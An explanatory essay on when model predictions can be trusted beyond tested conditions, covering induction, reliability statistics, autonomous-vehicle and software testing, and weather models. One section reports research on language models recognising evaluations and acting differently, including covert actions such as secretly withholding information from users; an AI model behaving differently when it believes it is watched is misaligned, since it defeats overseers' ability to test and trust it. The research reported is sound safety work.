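# Grounds for trusting a model's predictions beyond its tested range

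## What relying on a model beyond its tested range involves

A predictive model is any procedure that turns a description of a situation into a claim about what happens in it. Examples include Newton's law of gravitation, a computer simulation of air flowing over a wing, and a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. People gain confidence in a model by comparing its predictions with events, but they often then use it where no one has made that comparison, usually because it isn't possible yet. For example, engineers want to know how a reactor's steel will hold up after eighty years before any reactor has run that long, and climate scientists want forecasts for an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than instruments have recorded.

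Extrapolation means relying on a model's predictions for conditions outside the range in which anyone has tested it. This can be reasonable or reckless, depending on what a person knows besides the test results.

### The tested range and how a use can leave it

A model's tested range is the set of conditions in which someone has compared its predictions with what happened. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, defines a near equivalent, the "validation domain", as the region spanned by a simulation's validation points, which are the input conditions at which analysts have compared its output with experiments. The tested range can differ from the training range, which is the set of conditions covered by the data used to fit the model. For example, a company may fit a network to forty years of records and check it against one later year. Physicists may derive a law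 from a few experiments in one laboratory and later test it successfully across the solar system.

When a model has several inputs, its tested range depends on which combinations of values were tested, not just on the highest and lowest value of each input. Tests in hot dry weather and in cold wet weather cover both temperatures and both humidities, but not hot wet weather. Ten inputs with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, so a model with many inputs will usually have untested combinations between the tested ones as well as beyond them.

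Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a viral protein, and has checked it against laboratory measurements for 1,000 molecules. The chemist could go beyond this tested range in four ways.

The obvious way to leave the tested range is to give the model a new kind of input, such as a molecule heavier than any of the 1,000 or one with an element that none of them contained. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out of distribution. Their broader term, distribution shift, covers any difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives in use.

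Using a model on many more cases than it was tested on can also take it beyond its tested range. The chemist might run the model on ten million molecules from the same families, any of which could have been in the test set. If the model mishandles a structural feature that occurs in one molecule in 100,000, a test set of 1,000 molecules had about a 1% chance of including any with that feature, while the ten million will include about a hundred.

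Conditions can also change while the inputs stay the same. If the virus mutates, the model will still make the same predictions for the same molecules, but the correct answers will have changed because they also depend on the virus, which was never an input.

Finally, the chemist can let a search program choose the inputs. The program generates candidate molecules and keeps those the model predicts will bind most strongly, so it selects molecules whose binding the model overestimates along with those that do bind well.

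### Why the tests leave the question open

A small piece of algebra shows how little the tests fix. Take two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

Tests at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give the same results for f and g, because at each value one of the brackets in g is zero and the added term vanishes. At x = 6 the brackets are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their product is 120, and a tenth of that is 12, so g gives 18 where f gives 6.

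If a constant c replaces 0.1, the value at 6 changes from 18 to 6 + 120c, which can be any number, depending on c. The five results are therefore compatible with every possible result at 6. A sixth test, at x = 6, would eliminate all of these rivals, but it would leave a new family with an extra factor of (x − 6), whose members give different values at 7. Running more tests between 1 and 5 does not help either, because a function that equals x up to 5 and stays flat from there on would pass them all. Some real devices behave like that, such as a spring scale, which reads accurately until it hits its stop. Learning theory has a general counterpart, the no-free-lunch theorem: no learning method predicts unseen inputs better than another if all possible functions count equally.

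The same gap exists between the tests. At x = 1.5, f gives 1.5 and g about 1.83. According to NAFEMS, analysts who use a simulation inside its validation domain assume that the error at an untested interior point resembles the error at neighbouring validation points. In this example, at least, choosing the wrong function causes an error of no more than about 0.36 inside the tested range of 1 to 5, but the error grows to 12 at 6 and 1,512 at 10.

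The problem is much older than computer models. David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what entitles anyone to expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing. People know the colour and consistency of bread. They do not perceive whatever it is in bread that feeds them, which Hume called its "secret powers", and the next loaf might share the look without the powers. (The mutated virus is a case of just this kind.)

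Hume considered two kinds of argument that might justify an inference from past loaves to the next one. Logic alone cannot justify it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Experience cannot justify it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Both objections apply to the two functions. Logic cannot exclude g, because g contradicts none of the five results. Replying that straight lines have generally stayed straight only adds more points from inside somebody's tested range. Hume still thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what the inference was based on.

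Probability theory can state the missing premise more precisely, as the assumption that observations are exchangeable. This means that reordering them, for example by swapping a tested case with a future one, leaves their joint probability unchanged. In the encyclopedia survey *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural formal version of Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Someone who assumes exchangeability and gives each hypothesis a starting probability can calculate how likely another success is after a run of successes. The calculation does not justify the assumption, which would be false for the mutated virus.

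Saying that the future resembles the past is not enough either, because it does so only in some respects. In Henderson's example, someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far can't infer from this that they will be under 40 on the next. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If we predict that later emeralds will be like the ones already examined, we get two conflicting predictions for an emerald first examined after T. It will be green if it matches the others in being green, but blue if it matches them in being grue.

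In the example above, f corresponds to green and g to grue. Whether f looks simple and g contrived depends on the units. Because g is always increasing, an instrument maker could print a dial in units on which g is a straight line and f is not. The five test results would read 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on either dial. Preferring f therefore means preferring one dial, which requires a reason beyond the five results.

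### Facts that license an inference

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that the reason comes from facts about the subject matter. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The two have the same form, but chemistry texts routinely report the melting points of elements from measurements on a few samples, while nobody should trust the inference about wax.

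Norton argues that restricting the general pattern to "uniform" things does not repair it. Without particular facts about bismuth and wax, nobody can say what "uniform" means here except "the sort of thing for which the pattern works", which is circular. He also rejects the philosopher W. V. Quine's proposal to restrict the pattern to natural kinds, which would admit green and exclude grue. Norton argues that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists find out what the kinds are by looking at the central terms of their current theories.

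Bismuth and wax differ chemically. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, which justifies generalizing from a few samples to all of them. "Wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no comparable fact justifies the same form of inference for wax. Norton holds that every sound inductive inference depends on relevant facts in this way and is justified only as far as those facts hold, which he summarizes as "All induction is local." Even the generalization about elements has exceptions. Sulfur, for example, exists in several forms with different melting points, and it takes more chemistry to know where such exceptions are.

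If the case for an extrapolation is only that the pattern has held so far, it is hard to say how risky the extrapolation is or how to reduce the risk. If the case rests on a stated fact, people can investigate that fact. Suppose an engineer knows, on separate grounds, that the relation behind the five tests is a polynomial of degree four or lower. Exactly one such polynomial, f, passes through the five points, and g is ruled out because it has degree five. The engineer can now deduce the value at 6. Norton treats this kind of case as a limit in which the evidence and the licensing fact together entail the conclusion, but he adds that the risk has not disappeared. In this example, the engineer took the risk earlier, when accepting the claim about the degree.

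In a later book Norton insists that the facts that license an inference must be true of the domain, so a plausible falsehood cannot license one. In the 2003 paper he also holds that a fact can justify an inference whether or not the scientist is aware of it. That may be right about inference, but someone deciding whether to use a model needs evidence that the fact holds.

Such evidence comes mostly from other inductions, which need licensing facts of their own, and so on. Norton regards this regress as a normal part of giving reasons in science, and argues that no one has shown it to be infinite or harmful, though he leaves open how it ends. Henderson notes that Elliott Sober thinks a regress of this sort does lead to scepticism, and that Peter Achinstein and John Worrall have questioned whether Norton can do without general rules. In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a discussion of Norton's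 theory, Daniel Steel objects that the main disputes about induction turn on judgments about its proper standards and aims, which are not facts about any domain. This objection has some force, since two engineers could agree on everything about a reactor and still disagree about how much evidence its extended use requires. But it is still useful to look for the fact that would make a regularity continue, and then to ask how well anyone knows it, even if Hume's problem of induction remains unsolved.

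### Two questions and three sources of an answer

Extrapolation is more complicated for a model than for bismuth, because both the model and the world might depart from the pattern seen in the tests. We therefore have to ask whether the model still computes the same rule beyond the tested range, and whether that rule is still right there.

The answers can differ. Let f be the rule that a spring's stretch equals the load x on it, in suitable units. A program written to compute f returns 6 at a load of 6. If the spring gives way at 5.5, the program still computes f, but f is no longer right. Now suppose that the spring holds, but that a neural network fitted to the five measurements has learned g. At a load of 6, f is still right, but the network returns 18. The network itself does not change between loads of 5 and 6, but the description of it that its users drew from the tests no longer holds.

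People wrote the equations in a physical law or a simulation, so the first question is mostly settled, apart from numerical breakdowns, and the doubt is about the second. NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain* accordingly names "model-form uncertainty" as the dominant unknown there, meaning the error that arises when a simplification, such as a model of turbulence, no longer holds. Nobody wrote the rule inside a trained network, so both questions are open. Which doubts arise also depends on how a use leaves the tested range. A mutated virus affects only whether the rule is right, but an unfamiliar molecule can raise either doubt, whether it comes from a new region, a very large batch or a search.

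One of the three grounds people offer for an answer is a track record, also called behavioural validation, which is the evidence from a model's past predictions and their outcomes. It bears on both questions without separating them, since a correct prediction at a load of 3 shows only that the network returned 3 and the spring stretched by 3. Extending that success to a load of 6 requires a further premise, such as exchangeability.

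The model's mechanism is the set of parts and steps by which it produces its output. Knowing the mechanism addresses the first question. Someone who could read g inside the network would know, without running the network, that it returns 18 for an input of 6, but would still not know how far the spring stretches.

Background theory consists of independently supported claims that give a reason for a regularity to continue. Claims about learning, such as the claim that a certain training method tends to produce f rather than g, address the first question. Claims about the domain, such as the uniformity of elements, the physics of springs, or other knowledge of the world's mechanisms, address the second. The support for these claims must be independent of the track record. If the only evidence that stretch is proportional to load is that five points fell on a line, calling the proportionality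 a theory adds nothing to the track record.

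## What a record of correct predictions supports

People most often appeal to a model's track record, and statisticians can calculate how much a record of a given length supports. The simplest and most favourable case is a model that has made n predictions, all correct.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose each prediction has the same chance p of being wrong, and that an error in one case makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance of n correct predictions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. To find out how large p could be, set the chance of the clean record to 5% and solve:

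(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Any failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. (This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.) If the chemist's model had been right about all 1,000 test molecules, its error rate on molecules of the same sort would be below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 30,000 errors in a batch of ten million.

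Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this calculation to self-driving cars, counting each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

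The 275 million miles are a minimum. A single death along the way would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate were about the same as the human one. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at an earlier count. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its own analysis, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Even so, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*,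 a report by the French news site Clubic. A record must be much longer to support claims about rare failures than about common ones, and rare failures are often the most serious.

### Reliability that testing cannot show

Aviation engineers had faced a harder version of this problem more than twenty years earlier, and two papers from 1993 describe it. Kalra and Paddock mention neither paper, an omission that the safety engineer Ladkin noted with disappointment in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

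Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They argue that this is reasonable because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

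They then consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing should be:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. The observer would have to watch for a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to get even odds of another billion.

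Butler and Finelli of NASA reach similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculate that testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

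Testers might shorten the test by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose failure rate had dropped roughly exponentially as programmers removed its first few faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The frequent faults appear first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

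Another idea is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and use the majority answer. A few mediocre versions would make an excellent system if they failed independently, but an input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others, and in experiments the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. A developer's good record also helps only a little. An observer who had no opinion beforehand and has seen all n of the developer's products succeed should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

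Testing is feasible for some slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Flight-control software, however, receives ten or more inputs a second. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

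Littlewood and Strigini conclude that high confidence must come mostly from what the observer believed before the test. In their example, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts. They add that this belief needs a scientific foundation. A test record that is too short cannot provide that foundation, so it would have to come from knowledge of how the system works or from background theory.

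### What has to stay the same

These calculations all assume that the tests and the later uses are exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti showed that if someone regards an unlimited series of successes and failures as exchangeable, their probabilities are the same as if every case had one fixed but unknown failure rate. They can then learn about that rate from the tests and apply it to later cases. When conditions change, the tests and the later uses have separate failure rates, and the algebra above constrains only the rate in the tests.

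*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accordingly restricts calculations like Kalra and Paddock's to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software and explain why its test results are harder to extrapolate than a bridge's. Testing a steel part under twice the load it will carry is informative because load is an identifiable stress and more of it makes failure more likely. Software has no such scale, since a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. No one knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

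Waymo's record shows how much crash rates depend on where the driving takes place. In Waymo's data up to March 2026, human drivers had 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. The company therefore compares its cars with human drivers city by city, and only on surface streets. It also notes that none of its operating cities had significant snow. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million earlier miles, found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied by city. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample.

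A record from old conditions is still some evidence about new ones if there is reason to think the new ones are no worse. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence it provides. In their example, a car has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. An assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer season, because bad combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 9% of driving situations in that season and 14% in the colder one. Before any driving, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations in either season.

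Many different sets of prior beliefs fit this description, so the method uses the least favourable one. After 200 clean summer situations, it gives 84.4% confidence that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds very little, because the assessor's assumptions limit how much it can raise confidence. These figures are only illustrative. The winter record counts as evidence about summer only because the assessor judged, from weather and traffic data, that summer is no worse than winter.

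Changes to the model raise the same problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), developers probably cannot use data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component to support a reliability claim about a new one, because no one can explain the models well enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a company deploys in stages and recalculates a conservative bound as clean miles accumulate. This limits the harm from an early mistake, but each bound still applies only a limited distance ahead.

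### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model can also leave its tested range when it is used far more often than it was tested. Developers test a language model (a neural network that produces text) on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users may then send it billions a day. If a test of 900 queries produces no failures, the 3/n bound allows anywhere from zero to about 300 failures in the next 90,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to narrow this range by getting more information from each query.

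Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour of concern. If this chance is one in 10,000 for one query and one in ten billion for another, both will almost certainly look safe when tried once, even though the first is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour.

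The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as one in 90,000, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries.

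For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². This tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent, from −4 to −2. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%, far above the probability for any query in the test set.

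To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of several kinds of hazardous information, and divided them into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes and four models, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

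A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores, did worse, underestimating the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. The typical queries are apparently little help in predicting the extreme ones. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose undesirable actions in multiple-choice questions as its standing instructions varied, and those forecasts had smaller errors.

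Most of the experiments on hazardous information tracked the probability of one particular harmful answer, because a computer can calculate it in a single pass. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers instead. 75% of the time, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of a harmful answer would exceed one half. They also point out that small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

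The example of f and g shows why extending a line beyond the data needs a justification. Jones and colleagues take theirs from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods. One of its main results is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws from a single distribution follow one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In the pattern known as the Gumbel, the logarithm of the fraction of draws above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. In Norton's terms, this theorem is the fact that licenses the inference, and the ten data points only fix the slope and height of the line.

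The extrapolation is justified only if the scores follow the Gumbel pattern and the top ten lie far enough out for it to apply. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the behaviour certain. A set of 900 queries has less than a 2% chance of including such a query, while a set of 90,000 has an 83% chance, so a line fitted to the smaller set will almost always describe other queries. The theorem is still true, but 900 queries are too few to reach the part of the distribution where it applies.

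The most important condition is that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not study what happens when it fails. They note that people who want harmful answers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may find new applications for it. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in query volume. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, and it may, but it has not yet been tested at that scale.

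### Models that pass the same tests and then differ

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A problem is underspecified if many different models fit the data and pass the tests equally well. One of their examples is the first weeks of an epidemic. In the standard model, infections initially grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days they stay infectious.

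Suppose the early data show growth of 10% a day. This could mean that β is 0.2 and D is 10 days, or that β is 0.6 and D is 2 days. Both give a growth rate of 0.1 and fit the early data equally well, so a health official would have almost no basis in those data for choosing between them. But in the first case each person infects two others in total, and about 15% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each person infects only 1.2 others, and the peak is about 1.5%.

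D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained several copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina likewise gave similar results for the types of camera in their training data, but different results for a type that was missing from it.

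*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result. It compared many image classifiers' accuracy on their original tests with their accuracy on new data from different sources, such as satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. On most of these data sets, the relationship between the two accuracies was close to linear, so a model that did better on the original test also did better on the new data. The exceptions included some kinds of artificial image corruption and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

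The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same accuracy, which a line of this sort cannot separate. The line is also a limited guide to extrapolation. Models usually did worse on the new data than on the old, and finding out how much worse requires measuring several models on the new data. The new conditions are then part of the tested range, at least for those models. A researcher who assumes that the same line will hold for the next change of conditions is extrapolating again.

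The line can also slope the other way. In a 2022 paper, Damien Teney and colleagues reported real data sets on which some models with higher accuracy on the original test had lower accuracy on the new data. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. If most photographs of cows show grass, a classifier that relies on grass will do well on more photographs from the same source and badly on photographs of cows at the beach. Training it to use the grass more effectively will raise its accuracy on the original source and lower its accuracy on the beach photographs.

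Averages can hide groups of examples that go against the general trend. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), searched widely used sets of shifted data for such groups. They found large ones, sometimes more than half of a set, in which the models that did better on the original test did worse. They looked for these groups on purpose, so the result does not show that typical examples behave this way. But a hospital or company may well have cases that resemble one of these groups, and a good average would then be little help.

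### Models that can tell a test from real use

Language models add a further difficulty because they can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that computed f whenever an input looked like a test, and g the rest of the time, would pass any number of tests. The 3/n bound would apply only to inputs that look like tests.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people.

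Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning before it acted often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the altered version treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests, and we cannot tell how much from the 0.4% figure.

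In the same year, Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a related experiment. Researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the network that were associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

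More tests of the same kind cannot fix this, because they all share the features that mark them as tests. Developers can instead build tests from records of real use, as Jones and colleagues suggest for other reasons. This removes many of the differences between tests and real use, but only for uses that have already occurred. If a dangerous opportunity has never come up, a test of it has to be artificial.

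### Severe tests, varied tests and novel predictions

One reply is that people should consider how severe the tests were as well as how many there were. The philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo both argued that a test supports a claim only if it is severe, meaning that a false claim would probably fail it. The 3/n bound doesn't account for severity, since passing one easy test a thousand times gives the same bound as passing a thousand different hard ones.

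The two functions partly support the reply. One rough measurement at x = 6 would distinguish f from g, which a million tests at x = 3 cannot do. The severity of a test therefore depends on the rival being considered, and varied tests count for more than repeated ones because they exclude more rivals. But even after f passes at x = 6, it still has rivals that differ from it further out. A weather model that has done well in many climates faces a similar problem when forecasting record heat.

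Successful predictions are often thought to support a theory more strongly when they are novel. In the usual philosophical sense, a prediction is novel if nobody used the result to construct the theory. The standard example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that the sun bends starlight as Einstein's theory had predicted. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, describes the debate over such cases as a conflict between two strong intuitions. If a theorist adjusts a theory to fit a result, the fit may only reflect the theorist's ingenuity, whereas a surprising success seems to show that the theory has got something right. But the theory and the evidence are the same whichever came first. It would be odd to trust general relativity less if someone had measured the bending of starlight before Einstein started work.

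Syrjänen concludes that novelty has at most a modest advantage, and only in limited circumstances. One of his arguments is that scientists propose many theories and discard the failures, so some of the survivors will have made successful predictions without being true. For example, if 1,024 people each predict ten coin tosses at random, on average one of them will get all ten right. That person's predictions were all novel, but their chance of getting the eleventh toss right is still one half. Theories are not random guesses, but a reader still needs to know how many other attempts there were. Syrjänen proposes judging a theory by features of its predictions, such as how specific they are and how much they cover, whether or not the results were known beforehand.

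Requiring novel predictions guards against a model that is flexible enough to fit anything. A polynomial of degree four can pass through any five points with different x values, so fitting five points is no evidence for it, but correctly predicting a sixth would be. For this reason, machine-learning researchers hold back some of their data and test the model on it after training. These predictions are novel in the philosophers' sense, because nobody used the answers to build the model. Yet D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers all passed tests of this kind, which included no new conditions, and still disagreed about blurred images. Even a test under new conditions loses some of its value once developers use it to choose between models, because they will then keep whichever model happens to pass.

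Success in several new settings, none of which the developers used to build or select the model, is better evidence for extrapolation than a long record in one setting, but n is now the number of settings. If a diagnostic model has worked in ten new hospitals, the exact version of the 3/n bound still allows failure in up to 26% of hospitals, whether the model saw a thousand patients in each or a million. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in all five metropolitan areas it analyses, but five successes out of five would allow failure in up to 45% of cities.

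Even these figures hold only if the settings tested are a random sample of those where people will use the model. This is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to hospitals or cities instead of patients or miles. It is often false, because organisations tend to begin where they expect to succeed. Waymo, for example, chose its cities, and more successes in places without snow would be little evidence of how its cars drive in a blizzard.

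## Learned and physics-based weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between models trusted for their track record and models trusted for their basis in theory. Neural networks trained on past weather now have smaller average errors than the best physics-based models on many measures, but the physics-based models use laws that give a reason to expect them to work in new conditions. Such conditions occur regularly because land temperatures break heat records several times more often in a warming climate than they would in a stable one. Researchers can therefore compare the two kinds of model on weather more extreme than anything in the local record.

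### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for air motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose cells are about 9 km wide. The equations express general laws, such as the conservation of energy, which hold at record temperatures as well as ordinary ones. But clouds and other features smaller than a cell require simplified formulas, which modellers partly adjust to fit observations.

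A learned weather model is a neural network that takes a description of the global atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to about ten days. Developers train the network on decades of past weather, without giving it any equations of physics. Prominent examples are GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

Learned weather models still depend indirectly on physics. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with one of its physics-based models. Physics-based models also generally supply the starting conditions for a learned forecast. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that learned models shift the need for physics-based modelling rather than remove it.

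### The evidence that learned models fail on records

The main evidence for physics-based models comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 as the record and looked for later values beyond it. In 2020, over land outside Antarctica, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these records come from the same events. They checked each cell twice a day, so a heatwave that covers 1,000 cells for three days can count as 6,000 records.

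Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the weather is forecast), and all three learned models did better than HRES on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at short ones. The researchers found the same pattern for 2018.

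The learned models generally forecast too little heat on record hot days and too little cold on record cold days, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew much less than the learned models' for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, which would make their errors grow as the weather moves further past that value. According to them, HRES's errors grow less because physical principles allow it to extrapolate, while the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns.

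In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested directly whether a lack of extreme examples causes the shortfall, which comparing finished models cannot show. They trained one version of a network called FourCastNet on all the data and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. Both versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so their average scores did not reveal that the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 cyclones. It had seen weaker storms but did not extrapolate from them to the strongest ones.

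### Why an ideal forecast would also underpredict records

In October 2026, several groups argued that the comparison on records had been partly unfair. Their first objection was that small uncertainties in the current weather grow into a range of possible futures, and a network trained to minimise squared error learns to output a single number, the average of that range.

Suppose that on each of 100 days, given the available information, four temperatures are equally likely for the next afternoon: 37, 39, 41 and 43°C. Each occurs on 25 of the days, and the local record is 40°C. The best possible forecast of the average is 40°C every day, and its errors cancel over the 100 days. But on the 50 days that broke the record, the temperature averaged 42°C, so the forecast was 2 degrees too low. On the 25 days that broke it by more than 2 degrees, the forecast was 3 degrees too low. Even the best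 possible forecast of the average therefore underpredicts record-breaking temperatures, and the error grows with the margin by which they break the record.

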